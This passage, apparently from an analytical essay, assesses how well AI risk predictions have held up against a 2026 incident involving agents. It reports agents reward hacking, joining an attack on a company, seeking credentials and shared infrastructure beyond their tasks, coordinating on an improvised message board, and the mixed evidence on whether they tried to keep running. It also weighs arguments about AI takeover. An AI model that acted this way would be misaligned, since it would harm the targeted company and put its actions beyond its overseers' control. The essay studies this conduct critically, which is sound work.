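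The evidence of reward hacking is stronger now because reward hacking has contributed to an attack on a real company. Goal misgeneralisation remains hard to identify. The message board might be an example, if agents had learned to cooperate in training and then cooperated where they should not have. But OpenAI found that training had also reinforced the use of improvised channels, so the message board could equally be an example of reward hacking.

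Hadshar's finding on power-seeking is the most out of date. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as more broadly interested in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The investigators did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents were looking for access that might be useful later, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts.

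By the same argument, an AI should usually try to keep running, but the evidence for this is mixed. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs, though many of these agents had little computing budget left or had reasoned that the scorer would fail them anyway. Continuing to run is supposed to be useful only for reaching a goal, so an agent with no prospect of success loses little by stopping. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes the prediction harder to refute.

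Hadshar also reported that power-seeking may not have appeared by 2023 because existing systems did not pursue goals consistently enough. Many of the agents in 2026 ran for days, and OpenAI found that those it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. One of her suggested preconditions had come closer to being met, and something like the predicted behaviour followed. This prediction deserves more credit than a warning vague enough to fit any accident. However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither report describes any attempt to gain lasting power over people.

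### Catastrophes that remain untested

The worst predicted events have not happened. No AI has taken over the world or left humanity permanently powerless. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires AI systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests harm near that scale. Bostrom and Goertzel's dispute over whether a superintelligence would keep bad values or arrive at better ones remains unresolved, because nobody has built one.

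This lack of catastrophes is evidence against the view that systems like those of 2026 would take over the world, but it is much weaker evidence about whether more capable systems would. Suppose one person thinks an AI will attempt a takeover only if it can work undetected for months, and another thinks no AI will ever attempt one. Both would have expected no takeover by 2026, so its absence gives no reason to prefer either view. For the same reason, the smaller failures seen so far do not show that larger ones will follow.

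People who expect a catastrophe could keep explaining its absence by saying that AI is not yet capable enough. To avoid this, they would have to state in advance what level of ability they mean and what they expect to see when AI reaches it. For example, the case that AI will seek power would be much weaker if agents could work unsupervised for months and move freely through a developer's network, and investigators with full access to the records confirmed that the agents never sought access their tasks did not require.
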